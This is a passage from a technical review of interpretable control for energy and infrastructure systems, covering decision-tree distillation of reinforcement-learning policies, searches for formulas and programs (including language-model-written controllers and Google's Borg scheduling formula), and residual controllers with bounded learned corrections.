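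In Pong, the smallest tree with a perfect score had 769 nodes when Bastani and colleagues used VIPER and 7,967 when they used DAgger. For a score of 20 out of 21, the smallest trees had 127 and 3,459 nodes. Li and colleagues later got a perfect score from VIPER with trees limited to a size of 80. Bastani and colleagues wanted small trees mainly for formal verification rather than to make them readable.

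VIPER's mathematical guarantee does not cover the trees it produces. DAgger's proof requires a training method whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed student. Such methods exist when the loss is convex, which roughly means that it has no separate dips where training could get stuck. Bastani and colleagues prove a similar result for an idealised version of their method, but they acknowledge that the loss for decision trees is not convex and that they fit each tree with CART as a heuristic. CART chooses each test greedily, so it can miss a good tree whose first test looks unhelpful on its own. An engineer who uses VIPER therefore has to judge the finished tree by running it.

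Some training methods produce a network that outputs only a probability for each action, with no estimate of returns. VIPER then uses the logarithm of the probability in place of Q, so the weight reflects how low a probability the network gives its least likely action. That may not correspond to how much the action would increase energy use or reduce comfort.

The weighting has a second weakness when there are three or more actions. If their values are 10, 9.9 and 2, the state gets a weight of 8, the gap between the best and worst. Picking the second action loses only 0.1, but CART penalizes it as heavily as picking the third. Li and colleagues instead give each action its own penalty, here 0, 0.1 and 8, when they choose the tree's tests. They also object to the data DAgger adds, because it includes states that the teacher would never reach but that still affect the tree. In Pong, their method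 used only the teacher's games and did about as well as VIPER, and the states it visited were much closer to the teacher's. On three simpler tasks, it had the best score in 15 of 18 comparisons, though this somewhat overstates its advantage because they entered four versions of it against three older methods.

For plants with several controllers that have to cooperate, *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends VIPER by growing all the trees together, using the predicted actions of the other controllers to build each tree.

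### Soft trees

Most of the work on home energy uses a different kind of student. A soft tree replaces each yes-or-no test with a probability, which makes gradient descent possible. In Frosst and Hinton's version, the probability of taking a given branch at a node is

p = σ(β × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b))

The x's are the measured inputs, the w's and b are learned numbers, and β sets how sharp the test is. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Suppose a node in the heated-room tree uses only the electricity price, with a threshold of 0.30 and a sharpness of 20. At a price of 0.40, p is σ(2), or 0.88, so the "expensive" branch gets 88 per cent of the weight in the decision. At a price of 0.31, it gets 55 per cent.

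Each leaf holds a probability for every action. If the high-price leaf gives 19 °C a probability of 90 per cent and the low-price leaf gives it 10 per cent, then at a price of 0.40 the tree gives 19 °C a probability of 0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.1, or about 80 per cent. A slight change to any weight now changes this output slightly, so gradient descent can improve all the nodes at once.

The training program needs a measure of how far the tree's probabilities are from the teacher's. Gokhale, Karimi Madahi and colleagues (2024), in *Distill2Explain*, use a deep Q-network (DQN) as the teacher, which is a network that estimates the value of each action. They convert its values into probabilities P(a) proportional to e^(Q(a)/τ), where τ is called the temperature. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between these and the student's probabilities S(a):

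KL = sum over actions of P(a) × ln( P(a) / S(a) )

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they separate.

The temperature determines how heavily training penalises the student for mistakes between actions of nearly equal value. At τ = 1, action values of 10 and 9.9 become probabilities of about 52 and 48 per cent, so a student that slightly prefers the wrong action is barely penalised. At τ = 0.03 they become 97 and 3 per cent, and the student has to copy this unimportant choice almost as exactly as the choice between 10 and 2. Gokhale and colleagues chose 0.03 because it made training more stable. The effect depends on the scale of the action values, but a low temperature pushes a soft tree towards copying every decision equally, which VIPER's weights are meant to avoid.

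A trained soft tree is not yet readable, because every node may mix all the inputs and every leaf contributes to every decision. Frosst and Hinton use only the most probable leaf, which slightly reduces accuracy but means that one path explains a decision instead of the whole tree. The energy researchers go further and "harden" the tree by keeping only the variable with the largest weight at each node and turning the probability into a yes-or-no test.

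Hardening can change a tree's decisions. Suppose a node tests whether 0.6 × price + 0.5 × coldness exceeds 0.55, with both inputs scaled from 0 to 1. At a price of 0.5 and a coldness of 0.9, the sum is 0.75 and the test passes. If hardening keeps only the price, with the same threshold, the test becomes "price above 0.55" and fails in the same state. The hardened tree therefore differs from the policy that gradient descent optimised and can perform worse.

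*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) makes the tests in its bridge-maintenance tree yes-or-no but lets each one combine several variables, and then prunes the tree. This should preserve more of the trained policy than single-variable tests would, but the reader has to make sense of a weighted sum at every node.

Soft trees don't always learn better than ordinary ones. In experiments by Dahlin and colleagues, soft trees matched the hill-climbing teacher network most often with five levels and did worse when deeper. Beyond seven levels, they had more parameters than the network. They could not complete the racing task.

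### A home battery

*Distill2Explain* applies soft trees to a simulated Belgian house with solar panels and a battery. The household pays hourly market prices plus a fee based on its peak power, and sells electricity at a quarter of the purchase price. Every hour, the controller receives the price, the battery's charge level, the household's demand and the solar output. It can charge or discharge the battery at full or half power, or do nothing.

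The teacher network has about 4,800 parameters. The smaller of the two student trees has ten: a variable and a threshold for each of three tests, and an action for each of four leaves. The larger has seven tests and eight leaves. Gokhale and colleagues found that, averaged over five training runs, the trees' daily costs were about 5 per cent higher than the teacher's and 20 to 25 per cent lower than a rule-based controller's.

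The second comparison is less impressive than it looks. The rule-based controller resembles the ones that manufacturers build into home batteries, and is designed to use as much of the house's own solar power as possible, whatever the market price. Part of the 20 to 25 per cent probably comes from responding to prices at all, which a hand-written rule could also do. The 5 per cent loss is better evidence about distillation, and it is small for a tree small enough to print on an index card.

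One of the three-test trees, for example, charges the battery only when scaled solar output is above 0.47 and scaled demand is below 0.37. To compare tree and teacher, the researchers mapped both policies across a simplified version of the problem without solar panels. The tree's map had a few plain blocks, while the teacher's was patchy. At low demand, the teacher discharged a well-charged battery even when electricity was cheap, which Gokhale and colleagues call hard to understand even for experts. They don't test whether this behaviour costs money or contributes to the teacher's 5 per cent lead, so it is unclear whether the tree left out a fault or a useful part of the teacher's strategy.

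Training was unreliable. With a simple day-and-night price, three of the five runs at each tree size did well and the other two did noticeably worse. Gokhale and colleagues suspect that because gradient descent adjusts all the tests together, a change to a test near the top disrupts everything below it. An engineer can train several trees and install the best, but should evaluate that tree on new data, because its score will partly reflect luck. The researchers also found conflicting or redundant tests in some of the larger trees. They judged readability themselves and left a trial with householders to future work.

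The students also learned from a fixed set of states taken from the teacher's training, without DAgger's relabelling. The teacher's random actions while learning make this less risky, because they led it to states the finished teacher would avoid. A battery with hourly decisions also tolerates mistakes fairly well.

### A heat pump

Some of the same group at Ghent University, working with the manufacturer Daikin, tried to fix the unstable training. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees*, Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder build the tree one test at a time:

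1. Train the first test on all the data, and split the data according to its result.
2. Measure the KL divergence between each leaf and the teacher.
3. Turn the leaf furthest from the teacher into a new test, and train that test only on the data that reach it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the tree has its permitted number of tests.

Because the earlier tests stay fixed, a late change can't alter the rest of the tree. The tree also becomes asymmetric, with short branches where the teacher's behaviour is simple and longer ones where it is complicated.

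The teacher, again a DQN, controlled a heat pump in BOPTEST, a set of simulated buildings for comparing controllers. Its inputs were the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures and the lower limit of the comfort range, and it chose among five power levels. The reward combined discomfort with electricity cost. The researchers trained on two months of data and tested on 14 further days. They used trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 decision nodes.

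With enough nodes, the asymmetric trees came closer to the teacher's average daily reward than full trees with the same number of nodes, and they approached it faster as the node limit rose. The comparison is fair because both kinds of tree had the same teacher, data and node limit. But the test covered only 14 days in one simulated building, so it gives little evidence of how the trees would perform in a cold spell or a change of season that those days did not include.

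Van Puyvelde and colleagues assume that a tree with fewer nodes is easier to read, but they did not test this with users. The assumption is reasonable for trees of the same shape, but their method changes the shape. A full tree with 31 decision nodes needs at most five tests per decision, while an asymmetric tree with the same number of nodes could need as many as 31. An asymmetric tree with fewer nodes may therefore be easier to audit as a whole but harder to follow for a single decision.

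The method also retains two limits of plain copying. It expands the leaf that differs most from the teacher's preferences, which may not be the leaf where errors do the most harm. It also never runs the building with the tree and then queries the teacher on the states the tree reached.

### A battery in an office building

The least encouraging result comes from a real building's data. In *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026) used about three months of 2024 records from a campus office in Karlsruhe with solar panels and a battery. They trained six kinds of reinforcement learner on 80 per cent of the data and tested them on the rest. The best, A2C, earned 568.49 euros more than the existing controller. A decision tree copied from A2C earned 29.34 euros more than the existing controller, about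 5 per cent of A2C's gain.

Butt and colleagues conclude that the trees cannot replace the networks. They add that an operator who wants a simple, transparent system could still replace the existing controller with the copied tree, since the tree did slightly better.

However, the experiment was a weak test of distillation. The network could set any current between −60 and +60 amperes, but the researchers reduced its actions to charge, idle and discharge before fitting a tree with at most five levels. They did not use DAgger's extra states or VIPER's weights. They also fitted a tree to the existing controller, and that copy did 1,420.42 euros worse than the original. This suggests that the procedure may be at fault, even if small trees also have limits.

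The teacher's score may not be very stable either. When the researchers retrained A2C without humidity as an input, its gain fell from 568.49 to 32.5 euros. Humidity seems unlikely to affect battery control that much, so some of the drop may come from chance differences between training runs. If so, the gap between teacher and tree is also uncertain.

A more careful copying method can apparently keep much more of the teacher's performance. *Knowledge Distillation for Efficient Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning in Hardware-Constrained Energy Management Systems* (2026) describes work by Chen and colleagues on building energy, in which the copying took account of the value of actions and the students kept over 91 per cent. But those students were ensembles, which combine the outputs of several trees. To explain one decision, an operator has to follow a path through every tree and then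 work out how the results combine.

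## Searching directly for a formula, rule set or program

Distillation, even with VIPER's weights, treats any action that differs from the teacher's as an error, however well it works. Some researchers therefore skip distillation and use a search program that proposes formulas, rule sets or short pieces of code, tests each one on a model of the plant, and keeps those with the highest return.

The case for direct search is strongest when the readable policy has to be very small, because the small policy that best copies the network may not perform best. Suppose a network sets 22 °C on nights before a frost and 19 °C on other nights, the two kinds of night are equally common, and a formula is too short to tell them apart. The formula that copies the network with the smallest squared error sets 20.5 °C every night. The network never uses this setpoint, which may be too cool before a frost and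 wasteful otherwise. A search that scores return would compare the total return of each fixed setpoint over both kinds of night, and might well choose 22 °C.

The drawback is a harder search. Gradient descent can't turn addition into multiplication in small steps, and scoring a single candidate takes many runs of the plant model.

### Genetic programming

Genetic programming, which John Koza introduced in 1992, breeds formulas in a process loosely modelled on evolution. It stores each formula as a tree of operations, which is not the same as a decision tree. In "22 − 5 × price", the minus sign is at the top, with 22 on one side and a multiplication on the other, and 5 and the price are below the multiplication. Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, used roughly this procedure:

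1. Generate up to 1,000 random formulas and measure each one's return on a model of the plant.
2. Draw three formulas at random and take the best as a parent. Choose a second parent the same way.
3. Cut a branch from each parent and swap the two branches, which produces two new formulas (crossover).
4. Copy some of the best formulas and change their numbers, typically by about 10 per cent (mutation). Keep a changed copy if it does better than the original.
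5. Add new random formulas, measure the whole population again, and return to step 2.

They ran this for 1,000 generations.

For the heated room, one parent might be "22 − 5 × price" and the other "the larger of 19 and 22 − 0.1 × forecast". If crossover swaps the 22 in the first parent for the branch "22 − 0.1 × forecast" in the second, one offspring is

setpoint = 22 − 0.1 × forecast − 5 × price

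This formula responds to both weather and price. With a forecast of −3 °C, it gives 21.55 °C at the afternoon price of 0.15 and 20.3 °C at the evening price of 0.40. The other offspring is "the larger of 19 and 22", which is always 22. Crossover produces many useless formulas like this one, and selection removes them.

Formulas also tend to grow during the search. Subtracting a penalty for complexity from the return can limit this, but someone must then decide in advance how much return a simpler formula is worth. Hein and his co-authors avoid this choice by keeping the best formula at each level of complexity. They count 1 for each number, variable, addition, subtraction or multiplication, 2 for a division, 4 for a logical "and" or "or", and 5 for an "if". The heated-room formula above has three numbers, two variables and four operations, so its complexity is 9.

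The result is a Pareto front, a list in which each formula does better than all the shorter ones. An engineer can go down the list, see how much performance each extra term adds, and stop where the gain no longer seems worth reading a longer formula.

These weights measure how much of a formula there is to read, which is not quite the same as how hard it is to understand. The formula 20 + 0.1 × (10 − forecast) − 5 × (price − 0.20) always gives the same setpoints as the one above, but its complexity is 13. Some operators might find it easier to understand, because it starts at 20 and adjusts for how far the forecast temperature and the price are from normal.

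### Evolved formulas against copied ones

Hein and Udluft worked at Siemens on systems such as gas and wind turbines, where trying out a bad policy costs too much, so their method starts from recorded data. They train neural networks on this data to predict the plant's next state from its recent state and the chosen action, then use the learned model in place of the plant while evolving the formulas. The finished controller is a formula and does not contain the networks.

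For comparison, Hein and colleagues trained a neural policy on the same learned model, then used genetic programming to fit formulas to that policy's actions, which is called symbolic regression. They gave it populations of candidate formulas ten times as large as those used for the evolved formulas. They then tested all the policies on the true simulator, which the learned model only approximates. Each kind of formula had ten independent runs on each of three tasks. The scores below are penalties, so lower is better.

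The easiest task was the underpowered hill-climbing car. On the learned model, the neural policy had a penalty of 41.0, and evolved formulas with a complexity of 5 or more had a median of 41.8. Written out as a formula, the network would have a complexity of 1,581. The shortest evolved formula has a complexity of 1:

action = velocity

The formula pushes the car in whichever direction the car is already moving. This is enough to reach the top, although longer formulas get there in fewer steps. On the true simulator, copied formulas did almost as well as evolved ones.

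On the second task, balancing a pole on a cart, the network's penalty was 27.1, and evolved formulas with a complexity of at least 13 had a median penalty of 27.5 or less. On the true simulator, the evolved formulas did better than the copied ones at almost every size and varied less between runs. At a complexity of 11 or more, their median was also better than the network's result. The ten runs largely agreed on which variables to use and on their relative weights, so the formulas were probably not the result of one lucky search.

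The hardest task was the Industrial Benchmark, a Siemens simulator with the noise, delays and hidden variables of real plants. The controller adjusts three settings at every step to reduce resource consumption and wear. It can use 180 inputs, the last 30 readings of each of six variables. The network, with a complexity of 43,617, had a penalty of 165.5 on the learned model. The evolved formulas were typically worse there, although one run produced a formula that was slightly better. On the true simulator, however, evolved formulas with a complexity of 11 or more beat the network. The copied formulas failed badly.

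Hein and colleagues offer two explanations. The network's outputs may be too irregular for a short formula to match. The network had also overfitted the learned model, so part of its score came from the model's errors. A faithful copy would reproduce that behaviour.

The experimental design suggests further reasons. The fitting procedure weighted all mistakes equally and used only states from the network's own runs. On the Industrial Benchmark, the researchers also fitted a separate formula to each of the three actions and combined them based on copying error rather than return.

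DAgger and VIPER address the first two of these weaknesses, but Hein and colleagues used neither. Their results are therefore good evidence that direct search beats plain copying, but not that it beats the best copying methods. None of the formulas controlled a physical plant, and the network's poor performance on the true simulator may be partly due to its training. A more accurate plant model or stopping training earlier might have helped. Even so, a short formula has fewer ways to fit a plant model's errors, which is an advantage for a developer who has only recorded data and is consistent with the argument that scarce, noisy data favour simple models.

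### When the search should choose the rules

Industrial engineers have used fuzzy controllers for decades. A fuzzy rule might be "if wear is near 40, lower the speed by half a unit". The rule applies fully when wear is exactly 40 and gradually less as wear moves away from 40. The controller averages the outputs of all its rules, weighted by how strongly each one applies.

*Generating Interpretable Fuzzy Controllers using Particle Swarm Optimization and Genetic Programming* (Hein, Udluft and Runkler, 2018) compares two ways to produce such rules. In the first, the designer fixes the number of rules and the variables in each, and an optimiser tunes only the numerical parameters. In the second, genetic programming chooses the rules, variables and parameters together.

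On the learned model of the Industrial Benchmark, genetic programming found rules that were simpler and slightly better than the tuned rules. The evolved rules had a return of −5,635 at a complexity of 94, while the tuned rules reached about −5,700 only at a complexity of 129 or more.

Tuning hand-designed rules worked better than evolving rules on a version of the cart-pole task in which the controller must first swing the pole up. At a complexity of 63, the tuned rules had a median penalty of 47.05 on the learned model, while the best evolved rules of that size or smaller had 48.88. All four of the task's variables matter, so the designer could set up sensible rules by hand and use all the available computation to tune their parameters. But some evolved rules did better than the tuned ones on the true simulator, perhaps because the tuning had fitted errors in the learned model. A free search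 over rules seems most useful when a plant has dozens of sensors and nobody knows which ones the controller needs.

### Programs with a prescribed outline

An engineer who knows roughly what a good controller looks like can give the search an outline. In Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, this outline is called a sketch. For a simulated racing car, the sketch allowed if-tests that switch between PID controllers, and the search filled in the tests and the gains. One resulting program for the accelerator works as follows:

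- If the car is within 0.001 of the centre of the track, aim for an engine speed of 0.44. Otherwise aim for 0.40.
- Apply PID control to the difference between target and measured engine speed, with gains of 3.97, 0.01 and 48.79.

The program uses only two of the car's 29 sensors. Anyone who knows PID control can recognise it as an ordinary loop with two targets.

This method uses a neural network to guide the search, which looks for changes that bring the controller's actions closer to the network's. The improved controller then drives a lap and, as in DAgger, the network labels the states that the controller reached. The search stops when the reward no longer improves. Without the network, the search produced a program that took 127 seconds per lap on the easier of two tracks, compared with 62 seconds for the guided search. On the harder track, the unguided search reached its twelve-hour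 limit without finding a program that could finish a lap. The search also failed on both tracks when Verma and colleagues removed the sketch or the added states.

Two differences between the studies probably explain much of why Hein's formulas, unlike Verma's programs, did better without a network to copy. Hein's search could test about a million formulas on a fast learned model, while Verma's had to run candidates through simulated laps. Verma's copying also covered states that the program itself reached, unlike Hein's. Starting from a network may matter less than accounting for what happens when the candidate is in control.

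The programs were slower than the network on the training tracks. On the easier track, the network averaged 54.3 seconds per lap and the program 61.6. On the harder track, the times were 109.7 and 158.9 seconds, so the program took 45 per cent longer. But when both were tested on four tracks that neither had trained on, the programs finished on all four while the networks crashed on every one.

The researchers then made two sensors fail half the time, choosing two the program relied on. On the easier track, the program drove 1,976 metres before crashing, while the network drove 21. Each network had trained on a single track with working sensors, so more varied training might have closed some of this gap. Still, the sketch seems to have kept the program from depending on details of one track.

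π-Light, a 2024 method, applies the same general approach to infrastructure, producing readable programs for traffic signals. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025) cite it in *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, but object that such methods can only find programs that a predefined language allows. They propose having a language model write the programs instead.

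### Language models as programmers

Crossover cuts formulas without regard to what they mean, whereas a language model can read two existing controllers and write a third that combines their ideas. The usual loop gives the model a task description and some of the best programs so far, runs the model's new program in a simulator, stores the score, and repeats.

Language models are better at choosing a program's structure than its exact numbers. In *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025) therefore take the numbers out of each new program and tune them separately in 100 simulated trials. With a fairly small model of 7 billion parameters, this raised the reward on all five tasks. The reward rose from 533 to 591 for swinging up a pendulum and from 62 to 181 for making a simulated four-legged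 robot walk. Every program was under 35 lines long. Bosio and colleagues did not train neural controllers on the same tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how much performance the short programs give up.

Their printed programs also show that short code can be misleading. The program for catching a ball in a cup tests whether the horizontal distance between ball and cup is greater than −12.071. A distance is never negative, so the test always passes, and a second test in the program has the same flaw. In the program for a running robot, a comment correctly describes the first eight inputs as positions and the next nine as velocities. But the variable named "vel" contains the fourth, fifth and sixth inputs, which are positions, so a reader who trusts the name will misunderstand the controller. The search doesn't correct wrong names because they don't affect the score.

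Three other groups compared programs with neural policies trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) used the lunar-landing task in *Code Evolution for Control*. Hu and colleagues used lunar landing and a car-racing game, and gave the language model each program's score and images of the program's behaviour. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) used six Atari video games in *Code to Control*.

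| Work | Test | Program | PPO network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Lunar landing, average reward | 144 | 214 |
| Guo and colleagues | Lunar landing, success rate | 70% | 60% |
| Hu and colleagues | Lunar landing, new test cases | 0.819 | 0.846 |
| Hu and colleagues | Car racing, new tracks | 96.4 | 94.5 |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Six Atari games | Higher score in three | Higher score in three |

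Overall, the programs performed about as well as the networks, but some of these results are fragile. Guo's 59-line program appears to come from one extended search, in which the researchers scored each program on only ten landings. If the success rates also come from ten landings, the program's lead amounts to one landing. Its lower average reward suggests that it failed more severely when it failed. Shorter searches, with about 45 requests to the language model instead of 200, produced programs that succeeded 40 per cent of the time on average.

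Information about why a program failed seems to help a great deal. In Guo's shorter searches, a method that gave the model information about failures and hints about the task reached an average reward of 66.6. Two methods without this information reached 9.1 and 6.2. In Hu's car-racing experiment, adding the images raised the score on new tracks from 79.3 to 96.4.

In Ahmed's experiment with the game Pong, an early program moved the paddle towards the ball's current height, and the paddle arrived too late. After receiving a record of the game, the language model changed the target to where the ball would be five steps later and halved the margin within which the paddle stayed still. The score rose from −8 to 18 out of a possible 21. An engineer could read these changes and understand why they helped.

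In 72 per cent of Ahmed's 360 Atari episodes, the revised program scored below the best one already found in that run, so it is important to save the best version instead of the latest. The comparison with PPO also uses each run's best episode, which is weak evidence of how consistently a program plays. But the PPO networks trained for 20 million steps, while the programs needed fewer than 60,000 on most games.

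The choice of language model also affects the results. Hu's search normally started from a simple working policy. Without one, GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.667 on the lunar-landing training cases, while the newer GPT-5-mini scored 1.013. A score above 1 means a successful landing in every case. Several of these experiments used small or older models, so their results may understate what the method can do now.

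A readable program may also be easier to adapt when the plant changes. Ahmed and colleagues wrote controllers for the game Flappy Bird and then altered its physics. In three of the five cases where a controller failed, refitting its numerical parameters restored full performance without changing the code. Refitting was not enough when they reversed gravity. Engineers similarly retune a PID loop on an ageing machine while keeping its structure.

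Direct search optimises the reward as written, including any mistakes. One of Ahmed's controllers for a simulated humanoid earned a return of 473 while typically ending up 0.44 metres behind its starting point, because the reward included points for every step the robot stayed up. Similarly, a heating formula evolved with too small a penalty for discomfort would leave the room cold. The formula might make the problem easier to notice, but the search would not correct it.

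### The scheduling formula in Google's data centres

The best-documented case of working infrastructure using a formula found by search is Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. When a machine runs out of memory while some of its processors are still free, or the other way round, the remaining capacity is stranded because no further job can use it.

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind tool in which language models revise programs and an automatic test scores them. Starting from the scheduling rule already in use, the tool found a replacement that fits in a few lines of code. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job needs, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score for that job is

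score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Borg gives preference to the machine with the highest score, although it also considers other objectives. Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory, and three machines have room for it:

| Free cores | Free memory | c | m | Score | Left over afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 | 4 cores, 16 GB |
| 5 | 80 GB | 0.8 | 0.2 | −5.25 | 1 core, 64 GB |
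| 40 | 160 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 | 36 cores, 144 GB |

The second machine scores worst because the job would leave it with plenty of memory and almost no processor capacity. The formula penalizes this imbalance through its two ratios, whose sum is 2 when c and m are equal and grows as they move apart. The separate terms c and m lower the score when the job would take up more of the machine, so the emptiest of the balanced machines scores best.

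A reader can also work out what the formula does in cases nobody has tried. If c and m are equal, the score is never below −4, even when the job fills the machine completely. If one is at least four times the other, the ratios alone add up to at least 4.25, so the machine always ranks below every balanced one. The formula also fails if a job requests no memory or no processor capacity, because it would divide by zero. Google's real jobs presumably always need some of each, but a reviewer can see from the formula that someone should check this. Finding the same properties in a neural network would take formal verification or a lot of testing.

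Novikov and colleagues developed the formula on a simulator with past workloads and tested it on more recent ones that the search had not used. Google then installed it across all its data centres. Measurements since then show that it recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. The percentage is small, but the total is very large. Unlike the results from games and benchmarks, this one comes from equipment in daily use.

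The 0.7 per cent gain is over Google's previous rule, not over a neural network. Novikov and colleagues say they chose the formula over deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and install. They don't report how well the neural alternative performed or how much effort went into it, so outsiders can't judge how close the comparison was.

Borg first finds the machines that can run a job, and the formula only ranks them. A poor ranking can waste capacity, but it can't send a job to a machine without room for it. A newly discovered rule is therefore much safer to install here than in a controller that opens valves or switches power lines. The problem also suits a short formula unusually well, because only the job's two requirements and the machine's two free capacities matter.

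Searching over code does not always produce a readable controller. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update on the tool's later uses, reports new rules for managing stored data that cut unnecessary writes by 20 per cent. But for optimal power flow, the problem of running a grid's generators at the lowest cost within the grid's physical limits, the tool improved a neural network. The share of cases in which the network found a workable solution rose from 14 to over 88 per cent.

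## Keeping a classical controller and letting learning correct it

Distillation and direct search both remove the neural network from the finished controller. Some engineers would rather keep the network and limit what it can do. On this view nobody needs to read a network whose influence is small enough. They therefore favour the residual controller:

action = classical action + correction, with the correction held between −d and +d

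If the heated room's schedule sets 21 °C and the network can change that by at most one degree, an operator who reads the schedule and the limit knows the setpoint will be between 20 and 22 °C, even if they can't tell why the network raised it to 21.6 °C. This holds whatever the network has learned, and it holds during training too if separate code applies the limit.

### A method from robotics

*Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (Johannink, Bahl and colleagues, 2018) predates the limit and used corrections to make learning faster. A robot arm had to push a block between two standing blocks without tipping them over. A hand-designed controller succeeded in all 20 trials when the standing blocks were straight, but in only 2 of 20 when they were misaligned. With a learned correction added, the arm succeeded in 15 of 20 misaligned trials after less than three hours of training.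 *Residual Policy Learning* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2018) had similar success on six simulated tasks, some too hard for reinforcement learning alone.

Johannink and colleagues did not limit the size of the learned correction, and they say their stability argument for the hand-designed controller holds only if one neglects the learned part. The safety case for infrastructure therefore depends on adding a limit, d.

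### How far a limited correction can push a plant

For a simple loop, an engineer can work out the worst case in advance. Let x be the deviation from the target, such as how many degrees too warm the room is, and let x′ be the deviation one step later:

x′ = a × x + b × u

Here a is the fraction of the deviation that would remain without any control, and b is the effect of one unit of action. The controller pushes back in proportion to the deviation, and the network adds a correction r no larger than d:

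u = −k × x + r

Putting the second equation into the first gives x′ = (a − bk) × x + b × r. Each step multiplies the old deviation by a − bk and adds at most |b|d. If |a − bk| is less than 1, old deviations fade, and the repeated additions form a geometric series with the sum

|b|d / (1 − |a − bk|)

This is the largest lasting deviation the correction can cause. With a = 1, b = 0.5, k = 0.8 and d = 0.2, the factor a − bk is 0.6, so the limit is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 degrees. A network stuck at +0.2 would produce this deviation, since 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.25. If the occupants will accept only 0.1 degrees, the engineer can solve for d and get 0.08.

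The calculation assumes that the network's correction is in the worst possible direction. *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (2026) derives a comparable bound for robot arms and calls it conservative, partly because it makes the same assumption even though training pushes the network in the opposite direction. The framework also allows for outside disturbances up to a set limit. If a disturbance exceeds that limit, the arm settles further from its target than planned. Similarly, the 0.25 degrees in the room come on top of any deviation a cold wind causes.

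An integral term in the base controller gradually cancels a constant correction from the network, as it would any other steady error. This protects the room from a network stuck at its limit, but it also undoes a useful correction meant to last for hours. Engineers can avoid the conflict by letting the network correct the setpoint instead of the heater.

### Where the bound fails

The formula doesn't account for actuator limits. Some chemical reactors heat up faster as they get hotter, so suppose a is 1.2. With k = 1.2, the factor a − bk is again 0.6 and the bound is still 0.25. But suppose the cooling valve can deliver only actions between −1 and +1. At a deviation of 3, the controller computes an action of about −3.6, but the valve delivers only −1, and the next deviation is 1.2 × 3 − 0.5 = 3.1. Above 2.5, even full cooling can't bring the reactor back. The bound therefore applies only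 if the plant starts close enough to its target and stays there. Lakhani, Chowdhury and Lu (2021), in *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning*, add that an integral term's running sum keeps growing while an actuator is at its limit, which can make the loop unstable. The usual remedy is to stop the sum from growing during that time.

The bound also depends on the model being accurate. If the engineer believes a is 1 but it is really 1.3, the factor is 0.9 and the bound rises from 0.25 to 1. If a is really 1.4, there is no bound. Using MPC as the base does not help with this because, as Reiter and colleagues note, its guarantee of respecting limits also depends on a particular model.

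Tuning matters as much. With k = 3.9, a − bk is −0.95. The loop responds too strongly, and a learned correction that keeps changing sign can build up a swing of 2 degrees. With k = 0.1, the loop responds too weakly, and the bound is also 2 degrees.

Finally, loops can interfere with each other. Suppose four controllers like the first one all measure and adjust the same temperature. Their reactions add up, so the factor becomes 1 − 4 × 0.4 = −0.6, and the four corrections together can cause a deviation of 1 degree. With a fifth controller the factor is −1, and a deviation changes sign at every step without shrinking, even though each controller would pass a test on its own. *OpenG2G* (2026), a simulation platform for data centres that adjust their computing load to support the grid's voltage, includes a similar arrangement. In its simplest control scheme, every site applies the same gain to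 the same voltage measurements, so all the sites react in lockstep to the worst violation. The scheme may still be stable, but an engineer can't establish that by checking one site at a time.

### Voltage control on three simulated feeders

The most relevant infrastructure experiment concerns distribution feeders, the local lines that carry electricity to homes and businesses. Solar panels on a feeder can push its voltage out of the permitted range. In volt-var control, the inverters that connect the panels to the grid help correct the voltage by injecting or absorbing reactive power, which shifts the voltage without delivering net energy. *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026) describes the standard local rule, in which each inverter changes its previous output in proportion to how far the local voltage is from normal.

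In *Residual Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inverter-based Volt-Var Control*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) start with a more ambitious controller, an optimiser that sets all the devices on a feeder together to minimise power losses while keeping voltages within limits. The optimiser needs the electrical properties of every line, but operators' records of these are often inaccurate. To simulate these errors, the researchers gave it resistances and reactances 1.5 times the true values on two feeders and 1.3 times on the third.

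The network receives the power flows, the voltages and the devices' current outputs, and learns a correction to the optimiser's settings. A scale factor λ sets the correction's range:

d = λ × half of the device's full range

For a device with a range of −2 to +2 megavars (the unit of reactive power), λ = 0.5 allows corrections of up to 1 megavar either way. The program then limits the sum to the device's physical range. The researchers started the network with outputs close to zero and had it collect data for ten days before training began, so at first the controller behaved almost exactly like the optimiser alone.

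They trained on 300 simulated days with randomly varying load and generation, and measured how far each controller fell short of an optimiser with perfect line data. The optimiser with the wrong line data and no learned correction had the largest final shortfall. An unrestricted network, which chose the whole action itself, had a smaller one but performed poorly early in training. The residual controller avoided the poor start and had the smallest final shortfall of the three. The table gives the percentage by which each step reduced the unrestricted network's shortfall.

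| Feeder | Devices | Learning a correction, λ = 1 | Narrowing it to λ = 0.5 | Both | With a second correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 buses | 4 | 28 | 16 | 44 | 81 |
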